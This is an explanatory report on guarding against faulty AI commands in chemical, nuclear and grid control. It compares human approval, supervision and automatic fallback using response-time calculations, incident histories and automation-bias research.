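# Human approval or automatic fallback: guarding against bad AI decisions in safety-critical industry

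## Two ways to guard against a bad AI decision in a plant

Chemical works, power stations, nuclear plants and data centres use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise operators and, in some places, to control part of the equipment. These systems use plant measurements to produce a recommendation or a command, such as to open a valve further. Some of these outputs will be wrong, and a wrong command can cause a spill, start a fire or wreck a machine.

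Designers have two main ways to catch a bad AI decision before it does harm. With human approval (human-in-the-loop), an AI decision takes effect only after a person accepts it. With automatic fallback, the plant switches by itself from the AI to conventional controls or to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm. Human supervision (human-on-the-loop) falls between the two, as the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The problem predates AI, and engineers have argued for decades over how much to leave to people in the control room and how much to automatic protection. A plant that adds an AI system already has both operators and automatic protection.

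### How a plant is controlled

The basic unit of plant control is the loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something physical, such as a level, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value that the plant should hold, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to a device that acts on the process, such as a valve or motor, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. One loop can also supply the set point for another.

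The vessel in this example has a floor area of 10 square metres, and its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The liquid normally stands at 2.0 m and overflows at 4.0 m. It leaves at the bottom for the next stage of the process, and an AI system controls the inflow. In steady running, inflow equals outflow. The worst command the AI can give adds 0.5 cubic metres a minute to the inflow, which raises the level by 5 cm a minute. In a faster variant, all flows are ten times as large, so the worst command adds 5 cubic metres a minute and the level rises by 50 cm a minute.

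An operator supervises the plant from the control room, where screens show current readings and their recent history. The operator can change a set point or take manual control of a valve. When a reading leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes alarms from two kinds of automatic protection. A trip detects that the plant has passed a safe operating limit and returns it to a safe state, for example by shutting off the inflow. An interlock prevents a dangerous action, whether an operator or the control system ordered it. On the vessel, an interlock might hold the inlet shut while the drain is closed.

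Trips usually belong to a safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state whatever the ordinary controls do. The separation matters because a trip that relies on the ordinary controller's level sensor will fail if that sensor sticks. HSE also recommends fail-safe valves, in which a spring moves the valve to its tripped position when power or signal is lost.

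Engineers count a safeguard of this sort as a protection layer if it can stop an accident by itself and does not share failures with the others. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, from the control equipment maker ABB, lists in order the places where a plant can reduce risk: process design, normal operation, operator intervention, automatic shutdown, relief valves, a dike to hold what escapes, and emergency response.

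Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. HSE's typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system is 1 in 10, though exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may bring it down to 1 in 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* defines an alarm safeguard as including the sensor, the alarm and the equipment through which the operator acts, as well as the operator, and all of them have to work. HSE also limits the reliability that designers may claim for ordinary control systems, to no fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of running.

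Layers of protection can fail together without any AI, as they did at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank there was filling with petrol. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, the gauge that staff used to follow the filling stuck. An independent switch should then have stopped the filling, but it was not working, so nothing warned the control room. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded the next morning.

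### What the AI does, and how it goes wrong

In its least direct role, an AI system only advises the operator. On the vessel, it would display a suggested inflow, which the operator would enter or ignore. In a more direct role, the AI chooses the set point and a conventional flow controller adjusts the valve to reach it. In the most direct role, the AI moves the valve itself.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classifies AI by how much people still do. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, level 2 covers recommendations that a person vets and carries out, which amounts to human approval. At level 3, algorithms make decisions and conduct operations under human oversight, which corresponds to human supervision. The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation follows rules that people wrote in advance, as when a reactor's protection system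 acts because a measurement has crossed a defined limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines what the system does and when. This distinction helps explain why automatic fallback can work, since it uses predictable written rules to contain a system that has no such rules to inspect.

Operators sometimes want the AI to have a more direct role. In 2016, Google's data centres began using an AI that recommended cooling settings for people to apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found applying the settings took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. The successor system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent commands directly to the cooling plant. Heavier industry has followed. According to Control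 Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an AI has run part of a distillation process at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan for more than four years.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, describes a case similar to the fictional vessel. Developers in the chemical industry trained a machine-learning agent to control the level in a tank where a classic controller was inadequate, and after training it worked perfectly. Bye thinks engineers could come to trust such an agent if they limit it to a few inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and rely on back-up safety systems to handle the consequences of failure.

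Testing cannot cover every operating condition. A machine-learning system learns from examples of past or simulated operation, and a start-up after repairs or an unusual raw material may resemble none of them. The system will still produce a number, which may look no different from a good one.

The plant also changes after training. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, warns of drift, a loss of accuracy as new data differ from the training data or as engineers alter the process. Poor sensor data can make an AI just as inaccurate in an afternoon. If the vessel's gauge sticks at 1.8 m, a correctly working AI will keep calling for more liquid, because every reading indicates that the vessel is too empty.

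Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also err by inventing a plausible reading or a plausible cause for an alarm. Bye notes that engineers can to some extent verify that a machine-learning controller, like ordinary software, always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers have no such assurance with language models. Developers of language models may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, but nuclear process control, on Bye's figures, needs failure rates of around one in a million. CISA and its partners conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

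### One bad command under each arrangement

Suppose the meter on the vessel's outlet is faulty and reads too high. The AI, which matches inflow to outflow, responds with the worst command, an extra 0.5 cubic metres of inflow a minute. The level is 2.0 m and the level gauge is working.

Under human approval, the command first appears on the operator's screen as a proposal. The inlet valve does not move and the level stays steady while the operator compares the proposal with the level, the recent flows and whatever else is going on in the plant. An operator who asks why the outflow has jumped when nothing downstream has changed will reject it, and the error never reaches the process. If the operator accepts the proposal, the command goes to the valve and the level begins to rise by 5 cm a minute. From then on the plant depends on its alarms and its safety instrumented system, as it would without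 the approval step.

Waiting for approval is harmless here because the old setting was a good one. But an approval step that protects against bad commands also delays correct ones. If the outflow really had dropped and the AI had correctly proposed cutting the inflow, the vessel would have kept filling until someone approved the change.

Under human supervision, the AI's command opens the valve and the level starts to rise before anyone has checked the decision. The level reaches 2.5 m after ten minutes, or after one minute in the faster variant. The operator has to notice an alarm or the slope of a line on the screen, work out that the AI is the cause, switch it off and reduce the inflow by hand. The level rises another 5 cm for every minute this takes.

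With automatic fallback, conventional logic outside the AI checks each command against limits, which are fixed bounds on the AI's commands or on the condition of the plant. If the requested inflow exceeds the permitted maximum, the logic blocks the command before the valve moves. A command within the bounds goes through, and the logic continues to compare the level with its limit. If the level crosses that limit, the logic disconnects the AI and switches the valve to a baseline controller, which is conventional and predictable. On this vessel, a simple level controller that cuts the inflow as the level rises above 2.0 m would be enough. Alternatively, the logic closes the inlet and leaves the vessel in a safe state. An alarm alerts the operator to the switch, and the operator looks for the cause afterwards.

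In Google's cooling system, as Gamble and Gao describe it, the local control system checks each command from the AI against its own constraints. If the AI violates the safety constraints, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer is smooth to prevent sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI control at any time.

Fallback and the safety instrumented system both act on a threshold, but fallback acts earlier and can leave the plant running under the baseline controller. The safety instrumented system is the backup, with its own sensor and valve, in case the level keeps rising after the switch.

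### What each safeguard misses

The argument for keeping a person in the decision is that designers cannot list everything that will go wrong. According to Bye, some assumptions made in the design phase will always turn out false. Suppose a tanker has delivered the wrong liquid, one that reacts with what is already in the vessel. The inflow and level are both within bounds, so no limit on either will trigger. An operator who has read the delivery note, or taken a call from the loading bay, has reason to refuse the next command.

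But the same operator may not be watching. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves people with two jobs that don't suit them well, monitoring whether the automatic system is working correctly and, when it isn't, taking over or calling someone more experienced. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, which is why plants need automatic alarms. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the awkwardness of asking an operator to check a machine that the owner installed because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator.

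Approval keeps the person more active than supervision does, since every decision needs a response. But an operator who has accepted several hundred sound proposals has little reason to study the next one, and may start approving AI decisions out of habit without checking them, which is known as rubber-stamping. Bye asks whether, in the longer term, people who have only ever monitored or reviewed will still be able to step in.

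A limit does not depend on anyone's attention. It applies the same test at any hour and can act within seconds, which matters a lot in the faster vessel. But it responds only to the quantities and thresholds that someone chose beforehand, and only as well as its sensors allow. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. If the vessel develops a slow leak, the AI raises the inflow to hold the level at 2.0 m. A limit on the level is not triggered, and an operator who watches only the level sees nothing unusual, although the inflow has been rising for hours. An operator could catch the leak by comparing the inflow with the outflow, and a limit on the difference between them could also catch it, but only if a designer had thought of leaks.

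These weaknesses differ enough that using both safeguards is an obvious answer, and CISA and its partners ask for both. The benefit depends on the two not failing from the same cause. If the operator's screen and the fallback logic use the same level gauge, and it sticks at a normal reading, the operator sees a normal level and the level limit never triggers.

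## Working out whether a person has time to intervene

An operator who recognises a bad AI command still has to act before the liquid reaches the rim. Engineers begin with the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. In the vessel, the worst command raises the level by 5 cm a minute and the liquid starts 2.0 m below the rim, so the process safety time is 40 minutes. In the faster variant it is 4 minutes.

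Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, explain how engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler calculate the time for a real plant. They choose the measurement most closely tied to the accident, such as a pressure or a level, and apply a simple formula:

time available = (value at the harmful event − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

Often nobody knows exactly when a pipe or vessel would burst, so the engineers use the design limit of the equipment instead.

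The formula measures time from the alarm, whereas the standard definition measures it from the failure. The operator's window is the time from the alarm to the harmful event. If the vessel's alarm sounds at 2.5 m, 10 of the 40 minutes have already passed and the operator has 30 left. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) similarly divides the total for automatic trips into the time before the trip point and the time left to respond. Anyone who finds a process safety time in a plant's documents should check whether it was measured from the failure or from the alarm.

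Simple division works on the vessel because the level rises at a steady rate. Pressures and temperatures often don't, so Akintoye and Harrow check their results with a computer simulation of the plant. They simulated three failures in a unit that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. In one, they shut a valve at the top of a column, and the pressure climbed from its normal 0.6 bar, past an alarm at 0.9 bar, towards the design limit of 5.3 bar. In the others, a compressor overheated and a column ran low on liquid. In all three, the time available to respond was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarms, recommends as the minimum for a safety alarm. They concluded that an operator's response to an alarm could not serve as a protection layer in any of the three cases.

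The equipment also uses up part of the window. According to PTQ's typical figures, a temperature sensor inside a protective sleeve takes 5 to 40 seconds to register a change, and a shutdown valve takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch of valve size to close. These delays can take up much of a one-minute window, though they matter little in a 30-minute one.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

The human response has three parts, and Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, give working figures for the chemical industry. (IPL stands for independent protection layer.)

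Detection time runs from when a measurement crosses its limit to when a person notices. It can be very short if an alarm sounds in a staffed control room. If detection depends on someone walking past a gauge every four hours, Bridges and colleagues allow at least four hours. If it depends on a laboratory sample, detection time includes the wait for the next sample, the trip to the laboratory and the analysis.

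They use fixed times for the decision because assessors used to disagree about how long the same response would take. They allow 5 minutes for a clear alarm in a simple process, where the operator needs little or no diagnosis, and 10 minutes in a complex process, where the operator must work out the cause. Both figures assume continuous staffing and a written troubleshooting guide. The figures rest partly on a 1983 handbook for nuclear control rooms, which estimated a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40.

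Bridges and colleagues give no figure for a fault that nobody has seen before, and they do not let a plant count on an operator's response to one. This is a problem when the fault lies in an AI, whose errors may follow no familiar pattern. A plant can partly avoid the problem by having operators respond the same way whatever the cause. If the instruction for a high level is always to disconnect the AI and cut the inflow by hand, the operator can work out what went wrong later.

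The last part is the time needed to carry out the action. At least two senior operators and a process engineer estimate it, assuming the diagnosis is correct. If the three parts add up to more than the maximum allowable response time, the person does not count as a safeguard.

Bridges and colleagues usually want that maximum to be no more than half the process safety time. They also want it to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can respond entirely from the control room, and more than 10 minutes if the response involves work out in the plant. When the operator has less than 15 minutes in all, they require the plant to support its claim with a calculation or drills rather than expert opinion alone.

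These figures are approximate. Engineers apply the same halving to automatic safety functions, and Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls it a rule of thumb that seems to reflect a judgement about how cautious to be. The 5-minute minimum is far below the 20 to 30 minutes in EEMUA 191. The longer figure looks more suitable for an AI fault, at least where the operator must first work out that the AI is responsible.

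### Where to put the vessel's alarm

Suppose the vessel's operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 10 to decide and 4 to disconnect the AI and reduce the inflow. The response takes 15 minutes, and doubling that gives a 30-minute window. In 30 minutes the level rises by 1.5 m, so the alarm must sound at 2.5 m or lower. If it sounds at 2.5 m, an operator who takes 15 minutes stops the rise at 3.25 m, with 75 cm to spare.

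The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Case | Detect + decide + act | Doubled | Rise in that time | Highest workable alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vessel | 1 + 10 + 4 = 15 min | 30 min | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Little diagnosis needed | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 min | 20 min | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Operator must walk to a hand valve | 1 + 10 + 14 = 25 min | 50 min | 2.5 m | None (1.5 m is below the normal level) |
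| Faster variant | 1 + 10 + 4 = 15 min | 30 min | 15 m | None |

In the faster variant, the liquid would rise 7.5 m during the 15-minute response alone, in a vessel that overflows at 4.0 m. Moving the alarm wouldn't help. Even if it sounded at the normal level, the instant the AI went wrong, the vessel would overflow in 4 minutes, before the operator had finished deciding what to do, so no plant can rely on even a skilled operator in this case.

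The original vessel can have both safeguards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives an example with two alarm levels. The operator responds to "High", while a safety system responds automatically to "High High" and notifies the operator of its action. The vessel's 2.5 m alarm corresponds to "High", and its automatic set point should be higher.

The same time limit applies to human approval when the AI is right to propose cutting the inflow, because the vessel keeps filling until someone accepts the proposal. The operator must also review commands as fast as the AI issues them. Google's cooling system took new readings every five minutes, so a person who spent ten minutes on each resulting command would immediately fall behind.

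### The 30-minute assumption in nuclear design

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and to cope without human help for about that long. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

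ONR describes the 30 minutes, which did not come from timing operators, as a design principle. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The principle also leads designers to build safety systems large enough to work without operators, for example with enough cooling water in the tank. During the 30 minutes an operator may start a safety system early, but should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

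Under the nuclear assumption, the operator could not be relied on to stop the vessel overflowing. ONR assumes that the operator acts only 30 minutes after control room staff learn of the problem. With the alarm at 2.5 m, the operator would begin to act at 30 minutes, just as the vessel overflowed, and finish at 34. The alarm would have to sound at 2.3 m or below for the operator to finish in time, and 2.3 m would leave no margin. European nuclear regulators start counting even earlier, from the event that caused the fault.

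ONR allows exceptions for simpler equipment. A crane driver who hears an alarm might get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls, few faults are possible and the right action is always to stop. Someone supervising an AI is in a weaker position because they took no part in the recent decisions. ONR covers this case in a July 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, which says designers should allow for the time and information people need to understand the situation when they take over from a failed automatic function. The final version was due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

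In the United States, NRC's *Item B-17* traces the question to 1978, when the design of existing reactors required operators to act in some sudden disturbances. An earlier edition of the American standard that followed, as summarised by GlobalSpec, gives minimum times that a design must allow before it can count on an operator to act. Those times are not meant as a basis for procedures or training. The minimums in the chemical industry need the same care, since allowing 10 minutes does not show that anyone will respond within 10 minutes.

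### What 98 drills measured

Bridges and colleagues also report how quickly operators responded to alarms in drills. Three companies, with plants in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, ran 98 drills on 12 alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator an index card naming an alarm and the time allowed, then timed the response. The companies ran drills on all shifts and gave little warning of most of them.

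Every operator responded correctly within the time allowed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and the time allowed ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. For the alarm most like the vessel's, which warned of a high level in an ammonia column, operators took an average of 5.1 of the 15 minutes allowed. The average was less than half the time allowed for all 12 alarms, which suggests that trained people can meet the halving rule.

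The data are older than the 2026 paper. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) traces the method to papers from 2010 and 2011. The authors are consultants in this field, and the companies supplied their own results. The largest gap is that the drills measured deciding and acting but not detecting, because an operator who has just received a card already knows about the alarm.

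By the usual 95% standard, zero failures in 98 rules out a failure rate above about 3% but cannot show that the rate is any lower. If operators failed one time in ten, a run of 98 without a failure would happen only about once in 30,000 attempts, so the drills are strong evidence that these operators did better than that at the parts tested. If they failed one time in a hundred, such a run would still happen 37% of the time.

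Even the 3% depends on treating all the drills as one experiment. The companies thought this reasonable because operators performed similarly on different alarms. But four of the alarms had only five drills each, and operators who failed one time in ten would still pass all five 59% of the time. Repeated drills with the same people also provide less evidence than drills with new people.

Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate seen in drills because a real emergency is more stressful. An upper bound of 3% then becomes 6%. If the plant's target is a total failure rate of no more than 10%, that leaves about 4 percentage points for everything the drills did not test, including an unnoticed alarm, a broken sensor and a stuck valve.

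### Why an operator counts for 1 in 10

This is largely why safety analysis normally credits a person with a probability of failure on demand no better than 1 in 10. Bridges and colleagues put the best performance observed in plants for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about that level or slightly better. The regulator HSE likewise lets a plant claim that an alarm and its operator reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10. If the plant claims more, the whole arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet the standard for one.

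Plants cannot assume that operators will fail no more than 1 time in 10. Bridges and colleagues offer a formula that starts from an error rate of 0.0008 and adjusts it for practice and working conditions. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise good conditions, fails about 2% of the time. High stress doubles that to about 4%. Slight fatigue, which they regard as normal in the process industry, doubles it again to about 9%, just under the 1 in 10 allowed.

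Shortage of time raises the failure rate far more. If the operator has only about two-thirds of the time the task normally needs, the formula multiplies the rate by 10, so the 2% becomes 22% before accounting for stress or fatigue. A procedure that is at most 75% accurate multiplies the rate by 20, and Bridges and colleagues say that such accuracy is also normal in the industry. The multipliers are rough, and the consultants adjusted some of them using their own data, but they show why a training course and a written procedure are not enough to justify the credit.

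Bridges and colleagues add that when an operator's mistake causes a problem, the plant cannot count on the same operator to correct it, because the fatigue, distraction or misunderstanding behind the mistake may still be present. If an operator approves the vessel's worst command, the plant therefore cannot claim credit for that operator's response to the 2.5 m alarm. To claim credit for both the approval and the alarm response, the plant needs a different person to answer the alarm.

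### When many alarms arrive at once

All these figures assume that the operator has only one problem to deal with. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the vessel's operator needs ten minutes to decide what to do about one. If the operator first has to deal with three other alarms that take five minutes each, detecting the level alarm takes 16 minutes instead of 1, and the whole response takes 30 minutes instead of 15, by which time the vessel is full.

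Real alarm floods can be far worse. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute in a major incident at a nuclear power station, and an older study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms. An operator who has learned that most alarms need no action will have trouble picking out the few that do.

A flood of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how an electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning. Staff shut down all the units of the cracking plant except one, which they tried to keep running. In that unit, a pump kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid filled the vessel and flowed through the pressure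 relief system into pipework that could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which formed a cloud and exploded.

The explosion came about five hours after the trouble began, so judged by process safety time alone, staff had ample opportunity to step in. HSE found that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective, and that the control screens gave no overview of the process. ONR similarly warns its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

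A storm that sets off hundreds of alarms also pushes the plant into conditions that may be missing from the AI's training data, so the AI is more likely to make a mistake when the operator has the least attention to spare. The 15-minute response on the vessel, and the 1 in 10 figure that goes with it, should apply only if alarms during an upset are few enough for the operator to follow.

### Hazards of seconds and hazards of hours

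Some failures on an electricity grid develop too fast for a person to intervene, so designers automate the response. Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 Hz, which falls when generators supply less power than customers use. If the frequency falls too far, more generators disconnect and the whole system can collapse. The last defence is load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off some customers to restore the balance.

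On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line, and an offshore wind farm and a gas power station then cut their output within seconds of each other. The combined loss was 1,378 MW, according to National Grid ESO (2020), the grid's operator at the time. The operator was holding 1,000 MW of automatic backup, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source. The frequency fell so quickly that another 350 MW of small generators disconnected, according to the operator's technical report. MacIver (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, records that the frequency reached 48.8 Hz and triggered load shedding for the first time in eleven years, cutting off about 1.1 million customers.

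UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that load shedding arguably saved the system from complete collapse. The frequency returned to around 50 Hz within 10 minutes, the time Bridges and colleagues allow a control room operator for one difficult decision. If load shedding had required human approval, the grid could have collapsed before the operator decided.

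People still made the important choices, but in advance. The disconnections follow a plan that carries them out in stages, spreads them across the country and exempts hospitals and other critical services (Bialek, 2019). People also handled the recovery, which was slow enough for them to manage. The local network companies had reconnected all their customers by 6.30 that evening, a little over an hour and a half after the lightning.

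When a hazard develops over hours, a plant can rely on an operator instead of an automatic trip. Bridges and colleagues describe a group of storage tanks feeding a plant, where a low-level alarm leaves more than 60 minutes to switch to another tank. A 15-minute response uses a quarter of that, and even an operator who waited out the nuclear industry's 30 minutes would have half an hour left to act. Bridges and colleagues would accept the operator as a protection layer here, provided that the plant writes a troubleshooting guide and each operator practises the response once a year. With that much time, the operator can also check whether the alarm is false and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, which a simple trip cannot do.

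## Finding out whether human approval catches errors

An operator who has time to check a recommendation may still approve a bad one. The miss rate, the share of bad AI decisions that a check lets through, depends on how closely the operator looks, which a log of approvals does not show.

Suppose the vessel's AI recommends a new inflow every 15 minutes and an operator must approve each recommendation. Each operator then reviews 32 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and about 7,000 in a working year of 220 shifts. If 1 recommendation in 10,000 is bad, each operator sees a bad one about every 17 months. The plant needs about five operators to cover every hour of the year, and together they review about 35,000 recommendations a year, of which three or four are bad.

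Errors this rare give an operator almost no feedback. Someone who approved all 7,000 of a year's recommendations unread would have a 49% chance of never approving a bad one. Their record would then look as good as that of a colleague who had studied every recommendation, and the rest of their job would have been easier.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to do nothing when there is none, despite evidence to the contrary. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid has not flagged it. The vessel's operator makes an error of commission by approving the worst command, and an error of omission by leaving the inflow alone when the outflow drops and the AI proposes no change.

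Complacency is closely related. It means checking a system too little when it usually works, and it grows when other tasks compete for attention. The vessel's operator also has to answer alarms, take calls and run other equipment, and checking a recommendation that is almost certainly right takes time from that work. Checking less is partly a sensible use of time, which is one reason why telling people to be more conscientious has little effect.

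Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the habit can reinforce itself. Each correct recommendation raises trust, which leads the person to put less effort into checking. Because the system is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and the person learns that checking is unnecessary. Noticing a failure has a stronger, opposite effect. In one of their experiments, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust lost in a single failure. They draw on an earlier review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which treats complacency and most automation bias as problems of attention that depend on the person, the situation and the automation together.

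### Experiments in which the aid was wrong

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulation, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right.

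The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the instruments, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve people's average performance while making them much worse at noticing its mistakes, which is the purpose of having them approve its decisions.

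Manzey and colleagues used a task closer to plant control. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students had a long training session on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, took a test on its faults, and then supervised it. One group of 14 diagnosed faults without help. The other three groups of 14 received a computer's diagnosis and a warning to check it. In the group whose task was closest to human approval, the computer carried out the whole response once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

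The computer aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. In the version that resembled human approval, 5 of 14 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 and 7 in the other two groups with an aid. The groups were too small to distinguish these results.

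The computer logged which readings each student opened, and 11 of these 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. But they spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether people looked at the readings without taking them in. The simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about the readings. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped part of the check. The other five had looked at everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one.

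If a log records that the vessel's operator opened the level trend before approving a command, an auditor can conclude only that the trend was on the screen.

Miss rates vary a lot between experiments. In the second experiment, 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, less than half the rate in the first. Manzey and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments with similar aids, where the rates ranged from 21% to 75%.

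### Advice from AI systems

The aids in these experiments followed a script, but *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning system in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants dealt with faults such as a failed pressure controller, some with the AI's recommendations and some without.

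Participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster, and reported a lower workload. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated on the AI's suggestion rather than the written procedure. The two groups brought the plant back under control about equally well, but the group without the AI scored higher on overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in one place by recovery time and in another by how correctly people stabilised the plant. The abstract also says the AI improved participants' awareness of the plant's condition, but the detailed results show a decline.

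Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's advice as correct throughout, so their experiment doesn't measure how often people miss its errors. But in a setting that resembled a real control room, people shifted their attention towards the AI, which would be dangerous if its advice were wrong.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the team work. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and there were gains where people alone outperformed the AI.

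Human checks may still be useful despite this result. People and AI together could beat people working alone, and an average over ordinary decisions is weak evidence about a rare error that could overflow a vessel. But if the AI is right more often than the operator, an operator who overrules it freely will replace some good decisions with bad ones, and these mistakes can outnumber the errors the operator catches.

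The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. On many approval screens, accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a typed reason, which discourages reviewers from rejecting errors.

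### How far the results apply to plant operators

Most of the people in these experiments had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a realistic version of their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. A plant operator knows the equipment and may be standing near it, which is a strong incentive to check the AI's decisions properly.

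Expertise does not remove the problem, though. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots did better with the aid than without it when its advice was right, but worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently.

In the most realistic test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) put licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room and varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out. The crews' awareness of the plant increased with automation, and their handling of failures did not get measurably worse. Laboratory research predicts that more automation makes both worse.

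Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the automated aid never failed in that study. (DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation makes its failure more damaging, as a taller tree falls harder.) The failure was a valve that did not close, which a good aid might well help a crew handle. They also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. The objection about the aid seems decisive on the question of human approval, because an experiment can't show whether operators catch bad recommendations unless it includes some.

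Students may be reasonable substitutes for operators in some research. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from the US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that they can help identify safety problems caused by workload. That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to spotting a wrong recommendation, which depends on knowing how the plant should behave.

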